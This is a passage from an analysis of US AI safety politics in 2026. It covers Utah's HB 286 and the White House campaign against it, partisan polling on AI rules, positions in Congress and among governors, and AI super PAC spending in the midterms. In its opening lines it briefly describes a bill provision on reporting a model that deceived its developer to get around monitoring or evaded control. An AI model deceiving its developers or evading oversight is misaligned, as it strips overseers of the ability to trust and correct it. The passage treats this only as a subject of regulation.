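Fiefia kept the parts of SB 53 that sound most like the AI safety movement. His bill counts a model "evading control" among the catastrophic risks. Companies would have to report a model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. They would also have to send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from models they used internally. An employee punished for reporting a danger could sue for twice the lost pay.

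His main addition was about children. A large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would have to publish a plan to keep it from harming them, for example by encouraging self-harm. The developer would also have to report incidents in which a chatbot caused a child's injury or severe distress, if the same behavior by a human would count as reckless.

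Fiefia focused almost entirely on this second part when promoting the bill. He told legislators about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and whose family has sued OpenAI. The Utah PTA supported the bill because of what it might do for children (*Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, 2026). Fiefia did mention a cyberattack in which suspected Chinese government hackers had used Anthropic's Claude, but he seems to have said little in public about models escaping control. Wiener's sponsors had emphasized extinction, and the Utah campaign would have been a good test of the opposite approach if the legislature had voted on the bill.

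In the bill's first vote, on January 27, 2026, a House committee approved it 8 to 0, with two members absent or not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt testified in favor. Utah Republicans did not seem to mind Hollywood support, which had been of doubtful value to SB 1047.

### The memo

White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*, which relies on unnamed sources, says the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. One source said an official told Fiefia that nothing he did would make the official happy.

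On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. In it, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called the bill contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". It gave no legal argument and did not say which part of the bill it objected to.

The child-protection plan should have helped Fiefia, because at the signing in December Sacks had said of children's safety, "we're not pushing back on that." But the order exempts child-safety laws only from the preemption bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. It does not stop the task force or the Commerce Department from acting against them. An opinion piece in the Deseret News accused the White House of reneging on a compromise with conservatives. The accusation is fair if it refers to what Sacks promised, but less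 so if it refers to the order Trump signed.

It is harder to say exactly what killed the bill. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* describes the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moving to "circle" it, which postpones a vote while leaving the bill on the calendar, days after the memo. But the Deseret News reported that week that House leaders had already canceled a floor vote earlier in February over unresolved questions, and KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) also reports that the bill had been stuck since the start of the month. If they are right, the memo came too late to cause the first delay. The phone calls could have caused it, since they began at about the time the bill stopped moving. The bill never got a final House vote, and BillTrack50 (2026) records that on March 6 it went into the file of bills not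 passed.

Utah's leaders did not seem to view HB 286 as a Californian scheme. Cullimore, who had sponsored most of the state's earlier AI laws, favored regulating the products consumers use rather than "the underlying technology." The Senate president, Stuart Adams, worried that a patchwork of state rules could weaken the country in a race with foreign rivals. Mike McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, preferred another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which set rules for chatbots and did not cover frontier models.

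Schultz's choice suggests that the leaders were comfortable with rules for chatbots but willing to give up the rules for developers of frontier models, which have been the focus of the state campaigns. It also suggests that their problem was not with Fiefia or with AI regulation in general.

Governor Spencer Cox defended the state's right to regulate, but his reply to the White House drew much the same line between protecting children and regulating model development. "It's one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model," he told a conference in Washington. His objection began "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". KUER presented this as defiance, which it was on the subject of children. But Cox came close to conceding that model development, which largely includes catastrophic risk, is a matter for the federal government.

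### California's part in it

The Utah case suggests that the party behind a bill matters less than critics of the state campaigns think. A Republican wrote HB 286 and a committee in a Republican-controlled House approved it unanimously, yet the White House opposed it. If anything, the White House treated Utah more harshly than the Democratic states. Sacks had found SB 53 tolerable by itself and praised Governor Hochul for copying it, while the White House called HB 286, which had nearly the same duties, "unfixable".

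Part of the reason may be that the White House had the power to stop the Utah bill. Republican legislators have far more to fear from an angry Republican president than Illinois Democrats do. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The same story, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), found no sign by mid-June that the administration had sued any state or withheld money under the December order.

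The Utah bill also threatened the "blue state" argument. The administration was telling Republicans to override state laws because Californians write them, and that would have been harder to defend if Utah had a law with the same contents. No one in the White House has publicly given this as a reason, but Axios noted at the time that Congress was preparing for another fight over preemption.

Critics of the state campaigns can reasonably reply that California and New York had already passed laws on catastrophic risk by 2026, so Fiefia was bringing Republicans an idea that Democrats had made famous. On this view, Utah's bill was associated with Democrats no matter who sponsored it, and its failure is further evidence of the damage done by the state campaigns.

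There is some support for this. Axios pointed out that Utah's HB 286 echoed California's law. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian group in Utah, complained that the bill went beyond both California's and New York's laws and said he was "surprised to see it in Utah". Even Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, who defended the bill in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), warned readers not to mistake it for the rules of "deep-blue states", where he thought "safety" was often "a pretext for speech policing". His warning suggests that he expected some readers to make that association.

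But his article also shows that the association was weak enough for a conservative to dispute. He praised the bill for requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, the main provisions of the Democratic laws. The Deseret News opinion piece did the same. It described the bill as "far from being a 'woke' bill" and argued from the risk of superintelligence, quoting Sacks's admission of "a nonzero risk of AI growing into a superintelligence that's beyond our control".

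The committee vote is stronger evidence, because members approved the bill before the memo and four months after Newsom had signed SB 53 amid wide publicity. If being associated with Democrats were enough to sink the bill, it should have lost at least one of the eight votes. In public, none of the leaders who later backed away from the bill called it Californian, woke or the work of doomers. They may have held back out of politeness, but a Utah Republican looking for a reason to drop a bill would have little reason to avoid blaming California.

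The earlier Democratic laws probably did hurt Utah's bill in another way. Adams and the White House both complained of a patchwork, which would have been a much weaker complaint if no other state had rules for frontier developers. This is a real drawback of going through the states, but it isn't partisan, because Texas and Florida would have created the same difficulty if they had gone first.

The remaining explanations are the bill's content and industry pressure, which are hard to tell apart because both lead to opposition to rules for developers. There is more direct evidence for the first, since Cullimore stated his objection plainly and Schultz acted on a similar preference. The evidence for industry pressure is mostly about Washington. Technology companies and their trade groups had welcomed Trump's order, and Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. Michael Toscano of the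 Institute for Family Studies doubted the national security explanation because Sacks had also pushed to let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China. This is a good point about Sacks's consistency, but it doesn't show that a company asked anyone to stop the Utah bill.

Whatever its motive, the White House made the "blue state" argument more accurate when it succeeded in stopping Utah's HB 286. After the bill died, every state with a law on frontier developers was a Democratic one, and a Republican in Congress could reasonably conclude that such laws were a Democratic cause. Advocates had tried to prevent that impression by finding a Republican sponsor. They may be partly responsible for it because they started in Sacramento, but a Republican administration kept Utah from becoming an exception.

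### Fiefia's race for the Senate

Fiefia's career survived the fight. He ran for the state Senate the same year and defeated an incumbent, Dan McCay, in the June Republican primary. Axios reported that he made an issue of AI super PACs and the money of "tech oligarchs". Alex Bores lost his primary in Manhattan the same day, but Fiefia's result is better evidence of Republican voters' views, because only registered party members can vote in Utah's Republican primaries. His defiance of Trump's staff over AI did not stop them from choosing him, though they may also have had other reasons to replace McCay.

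In November Fiefia led his Democratic opponent by about 55% to 45% in preliminary results, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*. A ten-point lead is unremarkable for a Republican in Utah, but Schott (2026), in *How the 'blue tsunami' swept through Utah's legislative map*, found that the party's legislative candidates ran about 17 points behind their usual vote, with a similar swing nearly everywhere. Because the swing was so even, it is difficult to credit or blame any one candidate's position on AI. Cullimore, who had received the memo, lost his seat to a Democrat, according to KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat*, but it would be just as rash to attribute his defeat to HB 286.

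Fiefia told Axios after the primary that he would keep working on AI in the Senate: "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." After the November election, he listed his priorities as living costs, parental rights, growth and protecting children online.

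## Party differences among voters, members of Congress and governors

National polls make Fiefia's primary victory less surprising. Republican voters want most of the same rules for AI developers as Democratic voters. But most Republicans in Congress who have spoken about AI are enthusiastic about it and don't want the government to interfere. During 2026, however, Republican and Democratic voters began to differ in how much they worry about AI.

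### How worried voters are

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), Anderson and Bishop report that the two parties were equally concerned by June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. Democratic concern had risen 20 points since 2021, while Republican concern had fallen nine points since 2023.

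Critics of the state campaigns could cite that drop among Republicans because the fight over SB 1047 fell within those two years, but so did President Biden's executive order on AI and Trump's return to office. People answering a question about daily life may also be thinking of chatbots or job applications rather than biological weapons.

Two polls in the early summer of 2026 found the parties still fairly close. YouGov (2026), polling for The Economist, asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that supports safety rules, measured concern and excitement about AI. Two polls in September found much wider gaps. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports one, also conducted for The Economist. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026)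 reports the other, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | About 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| June 2025 | The same | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
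| June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI's growth | 61% | 52% | AI Policy Institute |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |

The September gap is probably real. Two pollsters found it within days of each other, and AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. It is less certain how much the gap grew over the summer, because the questions and polling methods differed. The share answering "very serious" also excludes Republicans who find the risks fairly serious.

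*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by then the leaders of frontier developers had called for a slowdown and Trump had rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China. If Republicans were following a party cue on the speed of AI, they had a very clear one from the president against slowing down.

Polling on fear of an AI catastrophe also predates the state campaigns. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Conservatives that year were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals, by 45% to 42%. By September 2026, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were worried, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

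Conservatives were as worried about AI in 2026 as they had been in 2023, and the gap opened because liberals became more worried. On climate change, by contrast, Republicans became more skeptical as Democrats spoke up. A party label may still have kept conservatives from becoming more worried about AI, since it grew far more capable in those three years and some of the people building it were asking to slow down. It is equally possible that liberals were reacting partly to an industry they associated with Trump. The polls can't separate these explanations, or show whether any party label came from Sacramento or the White House.

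In September 2026, 73% of Americans surveyed for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The university ran the survey with its own schools of computing and business. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The state laws cover both dangers, but advocates probably have an easier time explaining weapons and cyberattacks than models that escape control.

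### What voters want the government to do

The parties agree much more about rules than about how frightened to be. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute questioned 1,007 likely voters, and the polling company Verasight questioned 1,690 adults for its own report, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026). Both asked about measures similar to those in the state bills:

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
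|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory safety standards, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
| Companies publish their safety test results | 90% | 88% | Verasight |
| Independent review of the most powerful models | 91% | 87% | Verasight |
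| Government power to block a risky release | 83% | 80% | Verasight |

Democratic governors found some of these measures too strong. Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, and Hochul removed a ban on dangerous releases from the RAISE Act. Four in five Republicans, however, like the general idea of each measure.

Voters may like an off switch less in practice. The AI Policy Institute presented it as a statement to agree or disagree with, and people tend to agree with statements, especially when they aren't told of any drawbacks. It also recruited respondents from panels that anyone can join. In its better questions, people had to choose between two policies, each with drawbacks, and they still preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. These flaws would inflate support in both parties, so they distort the comparison between parties less.

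Sample size is a bigger problem for the comparison. The poll included about 339 Republicans, so any figure for them is uncertain by roughly seven points either way, and a five-point gap between the parties, or the lack of one, is weak evidence. Republicans in the poll were slightly more likely than Democrats to support a formal government review of advanced models before release, by 66% to 64%. On a similar AI Policy Institute question, reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*, Democrats were more supportive, by 76% to 64%.

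Quinnipiac's result is harder to discount because its question did mention a drawback. Quinnipiac asked adults whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 86% said yes and 9% said no. Even if all the opponents were Republicans, they would be a minority of the party.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules, with no mention of parties or politicians. The rules differed in whether they favored safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Respondents chose rules that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than rules that favored innovation, and this preference was especially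 strong in the United States, Britain and Germany. People on the left and right did not differ in how much they supported regulation or which rules they preferred. That finding combines all seven countries, so it could hide a divide specific to the United States. But it fits American polls, in which the parties differ little when the question is only about the rule.

Republicans and Democrats differ on some AI policies, and Democrats are not always the more supportive party. The AI Policy Institute found Republicans 11 points more likely than Democrats to support controls on exporting AI to adversaries and nine points more likely to support government tests of AI models for national security. Democrats were somewhat more supportive of coordinating with allies. According to Labow, the parties differed more over protecting the environment and competing with other countries than over human control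 of AI.

On preemption, Republican voters are closer to the 17 governors who opposed Cruz's moratorium than to the White House. Only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats told the AI Policy Institute that they would bar states from regulating AI. The most popular choice in both parties was to let states act until Congress passes a law. The Institute for Family Studies, which defended the Utah bill and campaigns against preemption, polled voters on preemption three times in 2025 and found heavy opposition in both parties each time. Its findings are more credible because other pollsters' results agree with them.

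Party matters when a question concerns who runs the government. In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. According to Anderson and Bishop, 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union, at 54% compared with about a third of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes the change, and the obvious explanation is that Trump was back in office. A Democratic president would probably reverse the gap in trust. Even so, when Verasight asked who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government.

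Few voters seem to think the issue belongs to one party. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. Labow reports that in September, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. The share answering "about the same" was highest for AI regulation, at 24%. These results suggest that the state campaigns had not led most voters to see AI safety as a strongly Democratic issue.

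Age often divides voters more than party does. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Fox News also found a larger gap between age groups than between parties when it asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation.

### Testing the label

Unlike polls taken at different times, experiments can show that a party label changes people's minds, because they give randomly chosen groups different information. Verasight ran an experiment on a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. It told only some respondents that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders, the country's best-known socialist. Naming him cut Republican support from 59% to 48%.

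This confirms that a party cue can affect opinions about AI policy, but each group had only a few hundred Republicans, so the true effect could be quite a bit smaller or larger than 11 points. The proposal lost about a fifth of its Republican supporters when Sanders's name was attached. If Newsom's name lowered Republican support for publishing safety tests by the same 11 points, it would fall from 88% to about 77%. But survey respondents see the name once, whereas the voters in Merkley and Stecula's climate study heard from Democratic politicians for decades.

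In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, an Institute for Family Studies survey of almost 6,200 people, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested reactions to candidates instead of policies. They randomly varied a congressional candidate's party and position on AI, then asked whether respondents would be more or less likely to vote for that candidate. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost favor even with Republican voters. In the most Democratic states, Republican voters preferred Republican candidates who supported preemption.

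Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor judges of what would change their vote, but the pattern makes sense. A Republican in California may favor preemption because it would let the federal government overrule a legislature that Democrats control, and a Republican in Louisiana doesn't have that reason. This is some of the better evidence that state laws written by Democrats push some Republicans toward preemption. It also suggests that the effect is strongest in states where Republicans have the least power, since the states where preemption is unpopular are the ones that most reliably send Republicans to Congress.

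Neither experiment tested the word "doomer", but Verasight did ask about the other insult, that companies support regulation for their own benefit. Only 9% of respondents thought AI companies' proposals were a genuine attempt to protect the public, while 43% thought their main purpose was to benefit the companies. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the government over a new model at the time, and 30% trusted the government more to judge a model's safety, compared with 14% who trusted Anthropic more. Among Republicans, the split was 38% to 9%. There was little evidence for Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture, but many voters evidently believe something like it about the industry in general. Advocates who accept help from Anthropic have to take that suspicion into account with voters in both parties.

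### Members of Congress

The parties in Congress are much further apart on AI than their voters are. In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of the Washington news site NOTUS used public statements and bills to classify 256 senators and representatives as generally positive about AI, generally critical or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of each party took the opposite side.

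Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective". Mathur usually classified members who sponsored a bill to protect state AI laws as "critical", and classified Senator Mike Lee of Utah as "positive" partly because of an article on making AI infrastructure easier to build. Neither action shows what a member thinks about catastrophic risk, and a senator could consistently want both more power plants for data centers and mandatory safety plans. More than half of the members of Congress had not said enough for Mathur to classify them.

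Mathur emailed every member to check the results. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements. Mathur also began getting anxious calls from press aides to Democrats in the "critical" group, who said the word was too simple. One of these Democrats, Representative Dave Min of California, had said at a roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if politicians didn't prepare for AI. His new statement called AI innovation exciting and the challenges serious, and Mathur moved him to "mixed". The first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. Without the changes, the Democratic figure would have been close to 70%, about the same as the Republican one. Only one Republican office asked for a new category, saying its boss was very positive about AI, not mixed.

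In the summer of 2026, Republicans in Congress were comfortable as the pro-AI party, but many Democrats did not want theirs to be the anti-AI party. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed to the money AI interests were spending on the elections. Some Democrats also worried about falling behind China. Their reluctance is some evidence against the claim that AI safety had already become a Democratic cause, though a politician can reject the label "critical of AI" and still support rules for frontier developers.

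Members who discussed the change linked it to Trump. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered Congress in 2023, said the president's decision to take a hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Magaziner has a partisan reason to blame Trump, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, also pointed to the president, praising him as the strongest voice on why America must lead in AI. None of the Republicans Mathur quotes blamed California's AI laws or mentioned doomers, although two of them represent California. They talked about China, innovation and the Democrats' general preference for regulation.

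Mathur wasn't asking about the state campaigns, so the silence about them is weak evidence by itself. The timing is better evidence. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, recalled that every member of the bipartisan House task force backed its recommendations, which came less than three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If the SB 1047 campaign, the loudest of the state campaigns, had turned House Republicans against AI safety, the task force's Republican members should have been harder to persuade to sign.

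### Governors and the 2028 election

Democrats outside Congress were more outspoken. On September 18, 2026, Newsom issued his executive order on AI safety, with an announcement that described "Donald Trump and Congress asleep at the wheel". The same day, Pritzker promoted the Illinois law by mocking Trump's view that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed: "And, of course, he is neither of those things." Harris had called for slowing down advanced AI earlier that week. All three are potential candidates for president in 2028. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) describes Democrats trying to claim AI regulation as their own.

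The policies were much milder than the speeches. Newsom's order sped up two laws on independent checks of AI models, which he had signed the week before with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The order also took up the idea of a kill switch, which frontier developers were already working on. Under the Illinois law, companies write and follow their own safety frameworks, and an outside party reports each year on whether they complied.

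A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, which would fill the gap Scott Wisor saw in the Illinois law. Anthropic backed the bill, and OpenAI backed a narrower version. A Republican who heard only the speeches would overestimate both the policy differences between the parties and the industry's hostility.

The state campaigns made this easier, but it is not simply the result their critics predicted. Pritzker could hardly have promoted an AI safety law if nobody had campaigned for one in Illinois, and Newsom took the kill switch from a bill he had vetoed. But Newsom was interested in AI before the campaigns began, and signed his first executive order on it in 2023. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, he turned down the chance SB 1047 gave him to lead on catastrophic risk. Harris had no state law to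 promote, and she took up the subject in the same week as the two governors.

That suggests national events mattered more. AI companies were asking for a slowdown, the public was alarmed, and neither Trump nor Congress had offered much, which gave ambitious Democrats an obvious opening. If Congress had passed even a modest law in 2025, Newsom and Pritzker would have had less to complain about. But this is the situation the critics warned about, because advocates who build their cause in Democratic states can't control how politicians there will use it.

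The cues also reach more people now that presidential contenders are giving them. But they can't have caused much of the gap that pollsters found in September, because YouGov started its poll on the day of Newsom's order. Any effect should appear in later polls.

Republicans were still pursuing AI as an issue in the states. Curi cites a count of more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, and Republican candidates for governor in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were attacking their opponents over data centers. Those attacks had little to do with catastrophic risk, and neither did some Democratic talk about AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a potential presidential contender, proposed halting data center construction but described AI as a bubble, according to a reader's reply to Herd's *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.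 People who think AI is a bubble are unlikely to worry about losing control of it.

### How long politicians and voters can disagree

Politicians can disagree with their own voters for a long time, as some have on gun control, if the voters care more about other issues. AI is an extreme case because people can consider the danger enormous and still not vote on it. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not list it among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A Republican in Congress who ignores such voters runs little risk, except perhaps over preemption in a strongly Republican state.

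Lundgren and Tallberg offer a socioeconomic rather than partisan reason for the disagreement. In their experiment, people with high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than other people did. Most members of Congress fit that description. This would help explain why many Democrats are also more cautious about regulation than their voters, though not why Republicans are so much more positive about AI than Democrats.

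The gap between Republican voters and their leaders could close in either direction. Voters may gradually adopt their leaders' view, and the September polls look like an early stage of that. So far, their worries have changed more than their opinions on policy. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too quickly, yet similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. If Republican voters stop worrying about AI, they may eventually stop supporting rules on it too.

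Republican leaders could also move toward their voters. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that added some oversight of AI companies. Herd argues that advocates should look for a presidential candidate in either party who takes the danger seriously. Most candidates will sound cautious about AI by the general election, so the real choice will come in the primaries. Herd acknowledges the worry that this could make AI safety partisan, but replies that voters' concern is mostly nonpartisan and that advocates can use conservative arguments to keep it so. That reply has been harder to make since September.

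Readers who replied to Herd's post were skeptical for other reasons. One thought AI would decide few primary votes and that "fantastical claims" had already hurt safety campaigns. Another went through the likely candidates and described Vice President JD Vance as knowledgeable about AI but dismissive of safety concerns. The next most likely Republican, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had said almost nothing about it.

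## The 2026 midterm elections

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the first chance for voters across the country to punish candidates for backing AI safety, and there is no sign that they did. Democrats won so heavily, though, that almost any position would seem to have hurt the Republicans who held it but not the Democrats.

Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, a gain of nine, and 260 of the 435 House seats, according to a mid-November count in *No One Asked, But… The Votes Are In* (No One Asked But...Politics, 2026). The day after the vote, *19 thoughts on the midterms* (Saul, 2026) had projected 256 House seats for the party. Democrats took Senate seats in Texas, Kansas, Mississippi and South Carolina, where they seldom win statewide, and flipped six governorships.

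### What the networks spent

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts election spending by AI-focused groups at $72.3 million, based on Transformer's tracker of the reports super PACs filed with the Federal Election Commission by November 6. Leading the Future and other industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million of that. The remaining $44.4 million came from Public First and its allies, who worry about catastrophic risk, and from Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two newer groups that are hostile to the industry itself and that Gage calls "AI Populists". The tracker counts these two groups as part of the safety side, so its totals don't show how much of the $44.4 million was theirs. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker with a higher total of $79 million across 68 seats.

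In 2025 few people expected the safety side to outspend the industry. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future seemed likely to "bulldoze through the midterms" when it launched. By October it had reported no new donations for a full quarter. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million by then, double their contributions at the end of 2025, but the network finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent. Stan reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

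Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Gage. That was twice what it had given by the time of Alex Bores's primary in New York.

About a third of the spending by both sides went into that primary, in which no Republican could vote. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates in safe seats. So only a small part of the $72.3 million went to races that could show how a general electorate reacts to AI safety.

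### Results by party

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election, backing the Republican Darline Graham. Estimates of the AI money behind Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The network also backed losing Republicans in Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st, although in North Carolina its money went to the primary, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). A smaller pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

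Public First had tried to build support in both parties. Four Democrats it backed won, and four of the five Republicans it backed lost. The table combines these results from Gage and White but leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future's candidates won.

| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
| Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 7 won |

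A candidate's party predicts the result much better than the source of the AI money does. The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Singer should have benefited if voters there had cared only about AI safety, but Moskowitz would still have been the likelier winner in such a year even if they had never heard of the subject.

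The best-known winner among the Democrats Public First backed was Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. He won California's 11th district, in San Francisco, and will succeed Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. That bill was the most disputed AI safety bill in the country, but it did not obviously hurt his candidacy. San Francisco was never going to elect a Republican, however, so his win doesn't show how voters in a divided district would react to the bill.

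The other three Democrats took seats from Republicans, which makes them somewhat better evidence. One was Manny Rutinel in Colorado's 8th district, where Public First spent $600,000 against the incumbent, Gabe Evans. A super PAC funded by Chris Larsen had already spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary. Backing from AI safety groups evidently did not keep a Democrat from winning a competitive seat. It may not have helped either, since Democrats flipped 49 House seats and most of those candidates had no such backing.

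### Public First's Republicans

The defeated Republicans matter more to the case against the state campaigns. If AI safety had become a Democratic cause, Republicans who accepted help from a safety network should have lost support among their own voters. Four of the five lost their races: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama, and Singer in Florida.

Public First's backing is unlikely to have caused these losses. The seven Republicans in the table with pro-industry backing also lost, so siding with the AI industry offered no protection. All five of Public First's Republicans had become their party's nominees, so Republican primary voters, the people most likely to object to a Democratic cause, had not rejected them. White reports that Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques win the Alabama primary. Marques then lost to a Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures,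 in a district redrawn to favor Republicans. That is a bad result for any Republican, but spending by cryptocurrency groups on Marques's side did not prevent it either.

Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the exception, but his victory had little to do with AI. Public First spent $263,000 on him in the primary, while a cryptocurrency network spent $13.5 million against his general-election opponent, the independent Dan Osborn.

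A better test than counting wins and losses would compare how far each of these Republicans ran behind the party's usual vote with how other Republicans did in similar districts. If the swing was as even elsewhere as it was in Utah's legislative races, voters were probably judging the party and paying little attention to candidates' views on AI.

### Eleven out of eleven

The populist groups have the most impressive record, since all ten candidates they opposed lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, with both opposing Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

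Nine of the ten targets were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Husted's defeat has many other explanations. Sherrod Brown, who beat him, was a well-known former senator, and the race drew more than $64 million of cryptocurrency money on Husted's side. The tenth target, Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, is a Democrat, so the wave should have helped him. His is the only one of the eleven results that the Democratic victory does not readily explain, though one race is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

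Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim also thinks members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's super PACs, because those groups did badly while the safety groups "won big". These conclusions are compatible, because a super PAC can gain a reputation for winning from a race it did not influence. Politicians who remember Bores's defeat in June may now also remember South Carolina, which would undo some of the intimidation Bores had predicted, whether or not voters there were thinking about AI.

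Public First's leader, Brad Carson, told Politico, "We showed our might." Leading the Future replied that it was committed to several elections and that 2028 would show "who actually cares".

### How much AI mattered to voters

People who think AI was important in the elections usually cite NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily when they chose a candidate for Congress. According to Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, 23% chose "crucial" and 33% "major". But voters could say this about as many issues as they liked, and they said it more often about others:

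| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| War in Iran | 74% |
| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centers | 56% |

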